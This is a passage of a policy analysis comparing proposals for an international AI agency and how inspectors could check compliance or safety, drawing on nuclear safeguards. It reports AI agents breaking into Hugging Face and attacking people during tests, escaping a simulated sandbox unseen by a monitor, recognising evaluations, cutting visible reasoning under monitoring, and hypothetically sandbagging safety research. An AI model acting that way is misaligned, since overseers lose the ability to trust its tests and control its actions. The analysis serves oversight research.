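ControlAI's proposals focus on loss of control. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called for a global limit on training compute and for a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Maas and Villalobos quote Miotti's description of the consortium as "the world's only advanced and secure AI facility". The consortium would share a discovery with outsiders only after showing that the discovery was safe.

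The group's *A Narrow Path* (2024) puts more weight on gaining time. In its first phase, countries would pass laws to "prevent development of AI that we do not have control of", aiming to stop superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to keep this arrangement from collapsing, and finally develop the science needed to build powerful AI under human control.

In the plan, hostile people matter mainly because they could threaten the halt. The international institutions would guard against "rogue development by state and non-state actors". The plan is about human extinction, so the police, rather than these institutions, would deal with a gang that used a permitted model to break into a hospital's computers.

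One of the plan's rules, a product of designing for a single danger, would forbid AI systems to improve other AI systems. When a reader objected that this was too costly, the authors replied that the rule would apply only to "found systems", which computers find by mathematical optimisation, and not to software that people write. Another reader asked whether that would still cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. Someone who fears that AI could rapidly make itself more capable might consider this the most important rule of all, but a body that only wanted to stop criminals would have little reason to adopt it.

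In the 2026 articles, Miotti keeps the same aim but proposes starting with an American ban. MIRI's approach is similar. Scher and colleagues list geopolitical instability and misuse as risks alongside misaligned superintelligence, but propose the same halt for all three.

### OpenAI's changing case for an "IAEA"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. According to the passage Maas and Villalobos quote, it could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict deployment. OpenAI's leaders wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what a chatbot may say.

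The proposal did not explain whether the catastrophe would start with a terrorist, a government or the AI system itself. It called for research on how to make a superintelligence safe, which suggests loss of control was at least a large part of the worry. But the authority's powers were broad enough to address any of these dangers.

Altman returned to the idea at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI and that it should be able to respond quickly as circumstances changed. This time he gave a clear example of misuse: people might use openly available biology models to create new pathogens. He also warned against letting one company or country control the technology. His emphasis had moved from inspecting superintelligence projects to international coordination and speed.

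By September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Altman was warning the Security Council about loss of control. The danger he stresses has changed more than the institution he uses as a comparison. That comparison fits either danger, so a government that agreed with him would still not know which kind of agency it had agreed to.

### How often the dangers share one mechanism

The table sets out the seven designs, counting ControlAI's two papers as one.

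| Proposal | Dangers named | Body and main powers | Separate machinery for each danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 statement | Existential risk from superintelligence | An authority that inspects, audits and restricts deployment | No, and it does not separate the dangers |
| Ho and colleagues | Misuse and accidents | A Governance Organization that sets standards and perhaps monitors | No |
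| Trager and colleagues | Misuse and accidents, in civilian AI | An organization that certifies countries, backed by members' trade bans | No |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Weaponization and loss of control | A council, an agency and a joint laboratory, with licences and bans | No, though military use might get its own protocol |
| *A Narrow Path* | Extinction from uncontrolled AI | National bans, then international institutions to sustain them | No, since it concentrates on loss of control |
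| Belfield | Unsafe or insecure AI, including misuse and loss of control | An agency that audits, backed by members' chip export controls | No, except in the allied project |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Malicious use and malfunction | Institutes that audit large training projects and can pause them | Partly, through a security audit |

Combining the two tasks makes sense for several reasons. A limit on training dangerous models works against both dangers, because a model that is never trained can neither escape nor help a terrorist. The same tests can show that a model is good at hacking, which matters whether a person or the model itself directs the hacking. A shared rule may also be easier to negotiate, because a government that fears terrorists and one that fears runaway AI could sign the same treaty for different reasons.

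In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues divide the work by opponent, treating rival powers differently from terrorists. They rely more on national policy than on an international body.

### Where misuse by states goes

It would be unfair to accuse the five combined designs of naming two dangers and then preparing for only one. Their tests, licences and security rules would help against both accidents and criminals. But most of these measures depend on a government that is willing to regulate its own companies, and a government that plans to misuse AI itself is a different matter. Several of the authors leave that case out or put it off:

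- Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes.
- Ho and colleagues treat arms-control agreements on AI development by states as a "more distant case".
- Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest a separate protocol on military AI, but do not work it out.
- Belfield's agency would check safety and security, and its mandate drops the IAEA's reference to military purposes.

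Trager and colleagues start with civilian AI because they expected serious risks to appear first in private companies, which built most of the leading models in 2023. They also expected military agreements to take longer, and hoped that civilian rules could serve as a trial for them. This is a sensible order for negotiations, but it postpones the hardest part of the security mission, which is dealing with secret state projects. A government that wanted to evade the civilian rules could also move its work into a military laboratory.

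The March 2025 treaty goes further, since its inspectors could look for a hidden training run without the host government's help. They would check the amount of training but not what the government intended to do with the model, so a state could comply fully and then use the model to attack its neighbours.

Only a few proposals consider that outsiders may not know whether an attack was deliberate. Maas and Villalobos describe one, an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which takes the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies as a precedent. Among other things, it would "reduce ambiguity about the extent of human intention" behind what an autonomous military system did. If a drone crossed a border, the other side would have a better chance of learning whether someone had ordered it to.

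Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, proposed an agency with a similar ability for AI in general. Its main "red line" would cover both weapons without meaningful human control and systems that might be impossible to contain. The agency would write safety standards, warn countries of emergencies, and develop the forensic skill to identify who was responsible for a "rogue" AI. Such skill could have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, when it had been attacked but did not yet know by whom.

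## Who and what would be inspected

Under most published designs, the same inspectors would deal with both misuse by states and loss of control. Where they would need to go and what they would need to check depend on which danger they are inspecting for.

An inspector concerned with misuse would start with countries and check whether any chips went missing between the factory and a declared data centre. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up. The inspector would then search for undeclared sites, ask cloud companies who rents their machines, and check whether a spy could copy the weights of the country's best models. The search would have to extend well beyond the best-known laboratories. The research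 group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and Google's and Meta's AI labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

An inspector worried about loss of control would start with the most capable models and go wherever people train, test or use them. At a company, the inspector would read the training tasks to see what behaviour they reward, list the agents working inside the company and the passwords they hold, try to reach the internet from a sandbox, and ask who read the monitoring alerts last weekend. A good reputation would not shorten the visit, because a company can lose control of its models without meaning harm. Nobody suspected OpenAI of wanting to attack Hugging Face. The inspector would also visit Britain's AI Security Institute, which builds no frontier models but where agents attacked outsiders during the institute's own tests.

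The two inspectors would often stand in the same room and ask different questions.

| Subject | Inspector looking for misuse | Inspector looking for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Has the government declared them all? | Can staff shut down an agent running there? |
| Customers | Who are they, and what do they want from the model? | What could their agents do before anyone noticed? |
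| Training | Did the project use more compute than it declared? | What behaviour did the training reward? |
| Test environments | Is the project rehearsing an attack? | Can an agent get out? |
| Agents inside the company | Do employees use them for spying or sabotage? | What can they change, and who reads their logs? |
| Model weights | Could a thief copy them? | Could the model copy itself to another machine? |
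| Staff | Could someone bribe an employee? | Can the person who sees a warning stop the run? |

### Which IAEA tools carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. The agency draws on what the state reports, what the agency's inspectors collect, and outside information such as news and tips from other governments. It compares these sources roughly once a year, so to escape notice, a false report has to agree with evidence that the state does not control. Krawec considers how technically complex each tool would be for AI, whether it needs several countries to take part, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start.

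Krawec examines three tools in detail and rates one highly feasible, a database that gathers news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then correct the tags and discard irrelevant items. A version for AI could collect model releases, patents and chip shipping records, and an independent research group could build it without anyone's permission. It would help both inspectors a little. But the warning signs at OpenAI in May 2026 were on an internal message board, where such a database could not have found them.

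Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about exports of uranium ore. AI developers already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests, and Krawec suggests that they also report incidents and announce when they are taking part in outside audits. Krawec sees this mainly as a way for companies to show that they are preventing misuse, such as help with chemical weapons. Voluntary reporting seems better suited to accidents, because a company that fears an accident has some reason to share what it learns, while a government with a secret hacking project has none.

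Krawec rates the physical inventory lowest. In nuclear safeguards, this is the itemised list of nuclear material that IAEA inspectors check against their own measurements. An AI company would confidentially submit a list of its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers this sound in principle but unrealistic for now, because no international body has the power to demand it.

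The inventory is the clearest example of a tool that carries over only to the misuse premise. Seals, trade records and searches for undeclared sites belong in the same group because they also show whether somebody has hidden or diverted equipment. A treaty that bans large training runs, like MIRI's, would need these tools too, to catch cheats. But they do not help an inspector find out whether a permitted model in a declared building is under control.

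The IAEA checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts these two checks for AI. OpenAI could have submitted a correct and complete declaration of its chips on the morning its agents broke into Hugging Face, so such a declaration does not show that a developer has its agents under control.

Environmental sampling, one of the IAEA's best tools, has no counterpart in AI inspections, whether they are designed around misuse by states or loss of control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) lists it among the methods that make the agency a model for controlling compute. A swab can pick up traces of nuclear material at a site that a state never declared, but training a model leaves no residue to sample.

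The inspectors would also need different skills. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them, whereas checking what an AI system can do requires comparable ability. A customs officer could learn to read a chip inventory, but judging whether a training method teaches agents to cheat takes someone who could have worked on it.

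### Chips outside the inspectors' reach

Even the misuse inspector's simpler job has a gap in it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three problems:

- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means following new chips from the factory into monitored buildings.
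- Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips outside those buildings.
- Preventing escape from the control regime means making sure that nobody uses monitored chips for forbidden work.

"Escape" here refers to chips, not AI systems. All three problems would still count as solved even if an agent broke out of its sandbox during a permitted test on fully monitored chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including MIRI's draft and *A Narrow Path*, and find that the proposals focus on escape more than on acquisition and detection. Seven of the eight would put inspectors on site, but only three would restrict exports of AI chips. Two list no means of finding hidden facilities.

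They also expect enforcement to fail first at detection. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips, and as a last resort officials could cut the power to a monitored building. A hidden building is harder to deal with because nobody will investigate it unless it looks unusual. A site with 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

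Sales records help trace frontier AI chips, but they don't account for all of them. Of the 20.2 million chips worldwide, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

These figures are rough. The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the analysis assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

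### Is compute still worth counting?

Chip inspections are useful only if the amount of compute indicates how dangerous a model could be. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) acknowledge using training compute as a stand-in for that danger. They say countries might ideally approve a safety case for each system, but they consider AI safety too poorly understood to base their analysis on that.

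By December 2026, training compute looked like a weaker stand-in for capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders usually overestimate Anthropic's training compute and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability.

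Several treaty proposals would treat such a model differently. A training run just under 10²⁶ operations would exceed MIRI's limit and the 10²⁵ ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for it, but would only ban runs outright starting at 10²⁷.

The disclosure also makes hidden projects look easier. At the chip speed that MIRI assumes, about 12,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A site with that many chips is close to the smallest that satellites reliably reveal. If algorithms improved by a factor of three to six in a year, the same ability would take only 2,000 to 4,000 chips. In an online thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements based on verifying compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest may have used more, and that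 the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require.

Data from OpenAI point in a similar direction, though their meaning is disputed. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and "loss" measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the compute and data used, would suggest a slowdown instead.

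If better methods caused the drop, an inspector who counted operations would have missed much of it. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated progress all at once, using more compute. In that case, a chip inspector would have foreseen part of the jump. The published data are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

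Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using loss as a shared measure for safety standards. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks loss is a better guide than compute alone, because it reflects gains in efficiency. But it doesn't cover the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That would be a bad result for an inspector worried about loss of control, because OpenAI found that rewarding task completion had strengthened its agents' habit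 of probing their limits.

Testing models' abilities directly would avoid these problems if the tests kept up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Compute still matters. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A hidden project with a few hundred chips that copied a leading company's methods might therefore gain much less from them than the company does. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

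Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵, with labour including the work of AI agents. In this formula, doubling research compute while holding labour constant would speed up progress by about 37%. Tadepalli argues that extra compute accounts for much of the acceleration that METR had attributed to AI itself, and that this favours rules restricting research compute.

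Such rules would require inspectors to check how a company uses its chips as well as how many it owns. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, with its purpose, user, model and data, and let auditors check the log. In their example, a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%. By Tadepalli's formula, that would slow software progress by about two-fifths if labour stayed the same. Dean and Larsen think that ordinary logging would be too easy to cheat but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

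Neither kind of count would catch a criminal who alters a published model. Gomes cites experiments in which training on a few dozen examples, and sometimes as few as ten, removed a model's safeguards. Such training takes too little compute for any practical threshold to cover.

### Inspecting models before release

Inspectors normally examine a product when a company is ready to sell it. For frontier AI that can be too late, whether the concern is misuse by states or loss of control. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A government's secret hacking model might never go on sale either.

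Companies also keep some of their strongest models in-house for months. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. An inspector who examined only public models in early December would have missed it. During those months, a company's staff can give a model access to internal code, security systems and the training of its successor, which is more than most customers would allow.

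Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of Anthropic's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These measurements and this access would help an inspector concerned with loss of control. The inspector would want to begin before a company first lets a new model work on the company's systems, and return as the model gains more access.

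METR has already tried something similar in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was accelerating research inside the company. Its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and assessed a report that relied on internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A chip inventory would contain none of this evidence. Anthropic agreed to the October assessment but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An international inspector would also have to visit companies that had not volunteered.

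### Where the two inspections overlap

Both inspectors would check the security of model weights, and much of their work would be identical. They would both ask which accounts can read the weights, which machines can send data out of the building, and whether an alarm sounds when a very large file starts to move. A limit on outgoing data slows down a thief and would also slow down a model trying to copy itself. The main difference is that the loss-of-control inspector also treats the company's own AI agents as a possible threat.

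Both inspectors would also want to know about large clusters. The misuse inspector needs a register of their locations and owners to work out which governments could be training a secret model. The loss-of-control inspector can use the same register to find where a powerful model could run, but would add the name of someone on duty at each site who can turn off the power.

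## Proof of compliance and proof of safety

Inspectors eventually have to stop checking and tell governments how confident they can be in the findings. Inspectors who counted chips can calculate how likely the count was to detect cheating, and any government can check the calculation. They can do a similar calculation after testing a model for dangerous behaviour, but the result means little if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

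Compliance evidence, such as a chip count, is evidence that an actor has kept to a rule. Safety evidence, such as a test that finds no dangerous behaviour in a model, is evidence that a system will not cause serious harm, whatever rules its makers followed. Designs against misuse by states rely mostly on compliance evidence. Designs against loss of control need safety evidence as soon as they let anyone build an advanced system. Even under a ban like MIRI's, governments would need safety evidence when they considered lifting the ban.

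### How nuclear inspectors make compliance measurable

Nuclear safeguards start from a decision about how much missing material matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further for a bomb. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are not the smallest amounts that could explode.

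The agency also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes that the state has already built the factories and practised the process.

| Starting material | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
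| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

These times help determine how often inspectors return. The agency's traditional goal is to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A state could instead take a little at a time, so inspectors also check the total over a longer accounting period.

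At plants that handle powders and liquids, the recorded and measured amounts never match exactly. Inspectors test whether the difference is larger than measurement error could explain, and usually accept about a 1% chance of a false alarm. At a very large plant, measurement error can be big enough to hide a theft. Chip inspectors would mostly avoid this problem because they can count individual chips, though they would need a rule for servers that are away for repair.

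None of this requires an opinion about a government's character. When the agency maps the routes by which a state could obtain bomb material, it does not judge whether the state intends to take them.

### How many servers to check

Suppose a data centre declares 1,000 servers with eight AI chips in each, on a list like the hardware inventory that Krawec describes. The inspectors want to catch an operator who has sent 160 chips to a secret project by emptying 20 servers and leaving them in place as dummies. Opening all 1,000 servers would take too long, so the inspectors open a random sample.

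Let N be the number of servers, d the number of dummies and n the number of servers the inspectors check. Each dummy has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the check, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. The inspectors decide what chance of missing them all they can accept, and call it β. Solving for n gives the formula that the IAEA uses:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

With N = 1,000, d = 20 and β = 0.05, the result is 139.1, so about 139 checks suffice (the IAEA rounds up to 140). The inspectors can leave more than 850 servers unopened because they need to find only one dummy to expose the operator.

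The IAEA commonly plans for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, depending on the case. At this data centre, these levels would require very different amounts of work.

| Chance of catching the operator | Servers to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12 |
| 50% | 35 |
| 90% | 109 |
| 95% | 140 |

The size of the site matters less than the number of servers a cheat has to falsify. If a data centre had 100,000 servers and the cheat still needed to empty 2% of them, 150 checks would be enough. But if as few as 16 missing chips mattered, which is MIRI's limit for undeclared clusters, the operator of a 1,000-server site would need to empty only two servers, and inspectors would have to open 777.

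Operators can also make each falsification harder to notice. An operator who took a single chip from each of 160 servers would alter many more machines, and 19 random checks would probably include one of them. But the server would still run, so the inspectors would have to count the chips inside. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every falsified server they open. If they recognised only half, they would need to check twice as many servers.

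Inspectors also need to visit often enough to discover a theft of chips before a secret training run finishes. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, 160 of Nvidia's H100s would take about 72 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which MIRI's draft bans training, so inspectors would have to return at least every ten weeks. Governments have not agreed on a significant quantity for chips. Any figure would need regular revision, unlike the eight kilograms used for plutonium, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a secret project needs.

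A more serious limit is that sampling covers only what is on the list. Von Knebel notes in *Case Study*, an account of IAEA safeguards, that Iraq was in theory fully compliant by the standards of 1990. Inspectors had been checking whether its declarations were correct, but Iraq had left its secret programme out of them. The agency has since looked for undeclared material too. If a state has accepted the extra inspections and the agency finds no sign of such material, it can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This conclusion is a judgement based on many kinds of information, and the sampling formula can't give a β for a building that nobody knows about.

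### How many tests would show that a model is safe?

Suppose the inspectors want to know how often an AI agent attacks outside computers when it gets stuck on a task. They run n independent tests and see no attacks. If the true rate of attacks is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The inspectors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

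After 300 clean tests, testers can say that the agent attacks in fewer than one task in 100. They would need about 300,000 clean tests to lower that limit to one in 100,000, and a single attack during testing would raise the number of tests needed to roughly 474,000. Even at the lower limit, a company that ran a million such tasks a day could not rule out ten attacks daily.

The two calculations are almost the same. For β = 0.05 and a fairly large d, the IAEA formula comes close to n = 3N/d, where d/N is the proportion of dummies. At 2%, this approximation gives 150 checks instead of 140. Compliance evidence is stronger in practice because the calculation's assumptions are much easier to satisfy for servers than for models.

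Inspectors can list every server in a building and choose which ones to check at random. Testers of an AI agent have to invent tasks, because nobody can list every situation the agent will meet, and 300,000 small variations on one hacking task may reveal little more than a few hundred would. A treaty can also define how many missing servers count as a violation. It is much harder to decide how rare attempts to escape human control would have to be to be acceptable, since a single success might be catastrophic.

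Engineers in other industries usually establish such low failure rates by studying a system's parts rather than testing the whole. A nuclear regulator can't watch a reactor for 10,000 years to confirm that severe core damage is rare enough, so engineers measure how often pumps, valves and generators fail, then calculate which combinations of failures would damage the core. This method depends on knowing how the parts of a reactor work together, and nobody yet understands a large AI model well enough to analyze it the same way.

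### When a model suspects a test

The 3/n bound applies only to conditions like those of the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and turned up the pollution controls. Regulators could have repeated the test 300,000 times without learning how much the cars polluted on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model could learn similar behaviour from training that rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

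On 2 December 2026, AISI published evidence that models suspect they are being tested, known as evaluation awareness. In one test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

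In the worst case, a model would always behave well when it suspected it was being tested. If it passed 300,000 tests but was suspicious in 96% of them, only the other 12,000 would be informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. Restoring the original limit would take 7.5 million tests. Even then, the limit would hold only if the tests the model mistook for real work resembled the real work it would later do.

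The institute's finding does not mean that things are this bad, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and still behave the same way. If it suspected a test equally often in ordinary use, its suspicions would not help it to behave differently there. A regulator needs to know how much the model's behaviour changes when it thinks nobody is testing it.

Anthropic has published a narrower measure, which the forum writer cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An automated audit of Mythos 5.2's internal processing found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Developers should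 aim for "evaluation invariance", which means that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. An invariant model could recognise every test without distorting the results. However, to show that a model is invariant, testers need some situations that it believes are real, and these are becoming harder to build.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. When Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's tests in July, it often reasoned that they were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This makes sense because a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation could behave just as badly.

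Watching agents at work avoids some of these problems because it covers real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

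In one experiment, researchers asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

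Reading the model's reasoning would help, but models increasingly solve hard problems without writing the steps down. Without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where a harmful plan would need long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

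### Underperformance on safety research

A model can also distort safety evidence when nobody is testing its own behaviour. Suppose a developer asks a model to attack a monitoring system so that researchers can find the system's weak points, but the model has ethical doubts about the task. An open refusal would not mislead the researchers. But if the model secretly makes a weak attack instead, the attack fails and the researchers may conclude that the system is strong. A regulator who reads about the failed attack would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

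Researchers could look for such behaviour by giving the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. Suppose the model would complete 10% of the tasks under the safety framing and 16% under the other. That gap is much easier to detect than a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks. If the tasks were independent, about 500 under each framing would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Regulators could require such comparisons for any model whose work supports its developer's safety claims. They would still have to guess which differences in framing matter, and a model that recognised the comparison could defeat it.

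### What a safety case can establish

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, so developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that an assurance regulator would judge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains something close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings supports an assessment of overall risk with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't noticed, and that expected harm from known misalignment is low.

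Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned throughout its behaviour and nobody knew. Its case therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such misalignment exists. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, which draw on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour.

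Four arguments help most if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each had a 20% chance of missing serious misalignment. The chance that all four missed it would be about one in 600 if they were independent, but could be as high as one in five if one mistaken assumption could undermine them all. Evaluation awareness might undermine all four, since it could mislead researchers about both the earlier models and the new ones. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

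METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but removed nothing. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic had aligned or contained them well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

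Such agreement does not last long. The easiest argument to check at the moment is that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, because checking it doesn't require knowing the model's motives. But this argument weakens each time the model improves, and it depends on tests that bring out the model's full capabilities. Once it no longer holds, the developer has to show that its safeguards would work or that the model would not try to defeat them.

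A model can also cross a compliance threshold while the risk of catastrophe remains low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR, which had much better access to the company's data this time, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A compliance inspector might have had to report a crossed threshold even though a safety reviewer saw no emergency. The threshold was also harder to measure than the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear safeguards define as a significant quantity, and the company had set it itself. Anthropic's report lists recent changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, whereas a state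 under nuclear safeguards cannot revise the significant quantity.

A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had overlooked the danger that caused the fire, partly because everyone already assumed that the aircraft was safe. AI regulators could make the same mistake with a model that millions of people have used without obvious trouble.

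Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying safety cases. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, says scientists have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to take control from people. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to pass them. The companies' public claims are also too general to confirm or refute. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could reach their own conclusions.

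This objection is strong against treating an approved safety case as proof, but weaker against requiring one, because a developer who has to write down an argument also has to say what it depends on. Suppose a company argues that its agents are safe because a monitor reads all their reasoning and can stop them. An inspector may be unable to judge whether the monitor would catch every dangerous plan, but can easily check whether it was running on a given day. Such a monitor was not running during OpenAI's hacking tests in July. A safety case can therefore turn part of the safety question into rules that inspectors can check using ordinary compliance evidence. The rest, including whether a model has learned to avoid the monitor, still depends on science that does not yet exist.

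### When to lift restrictions

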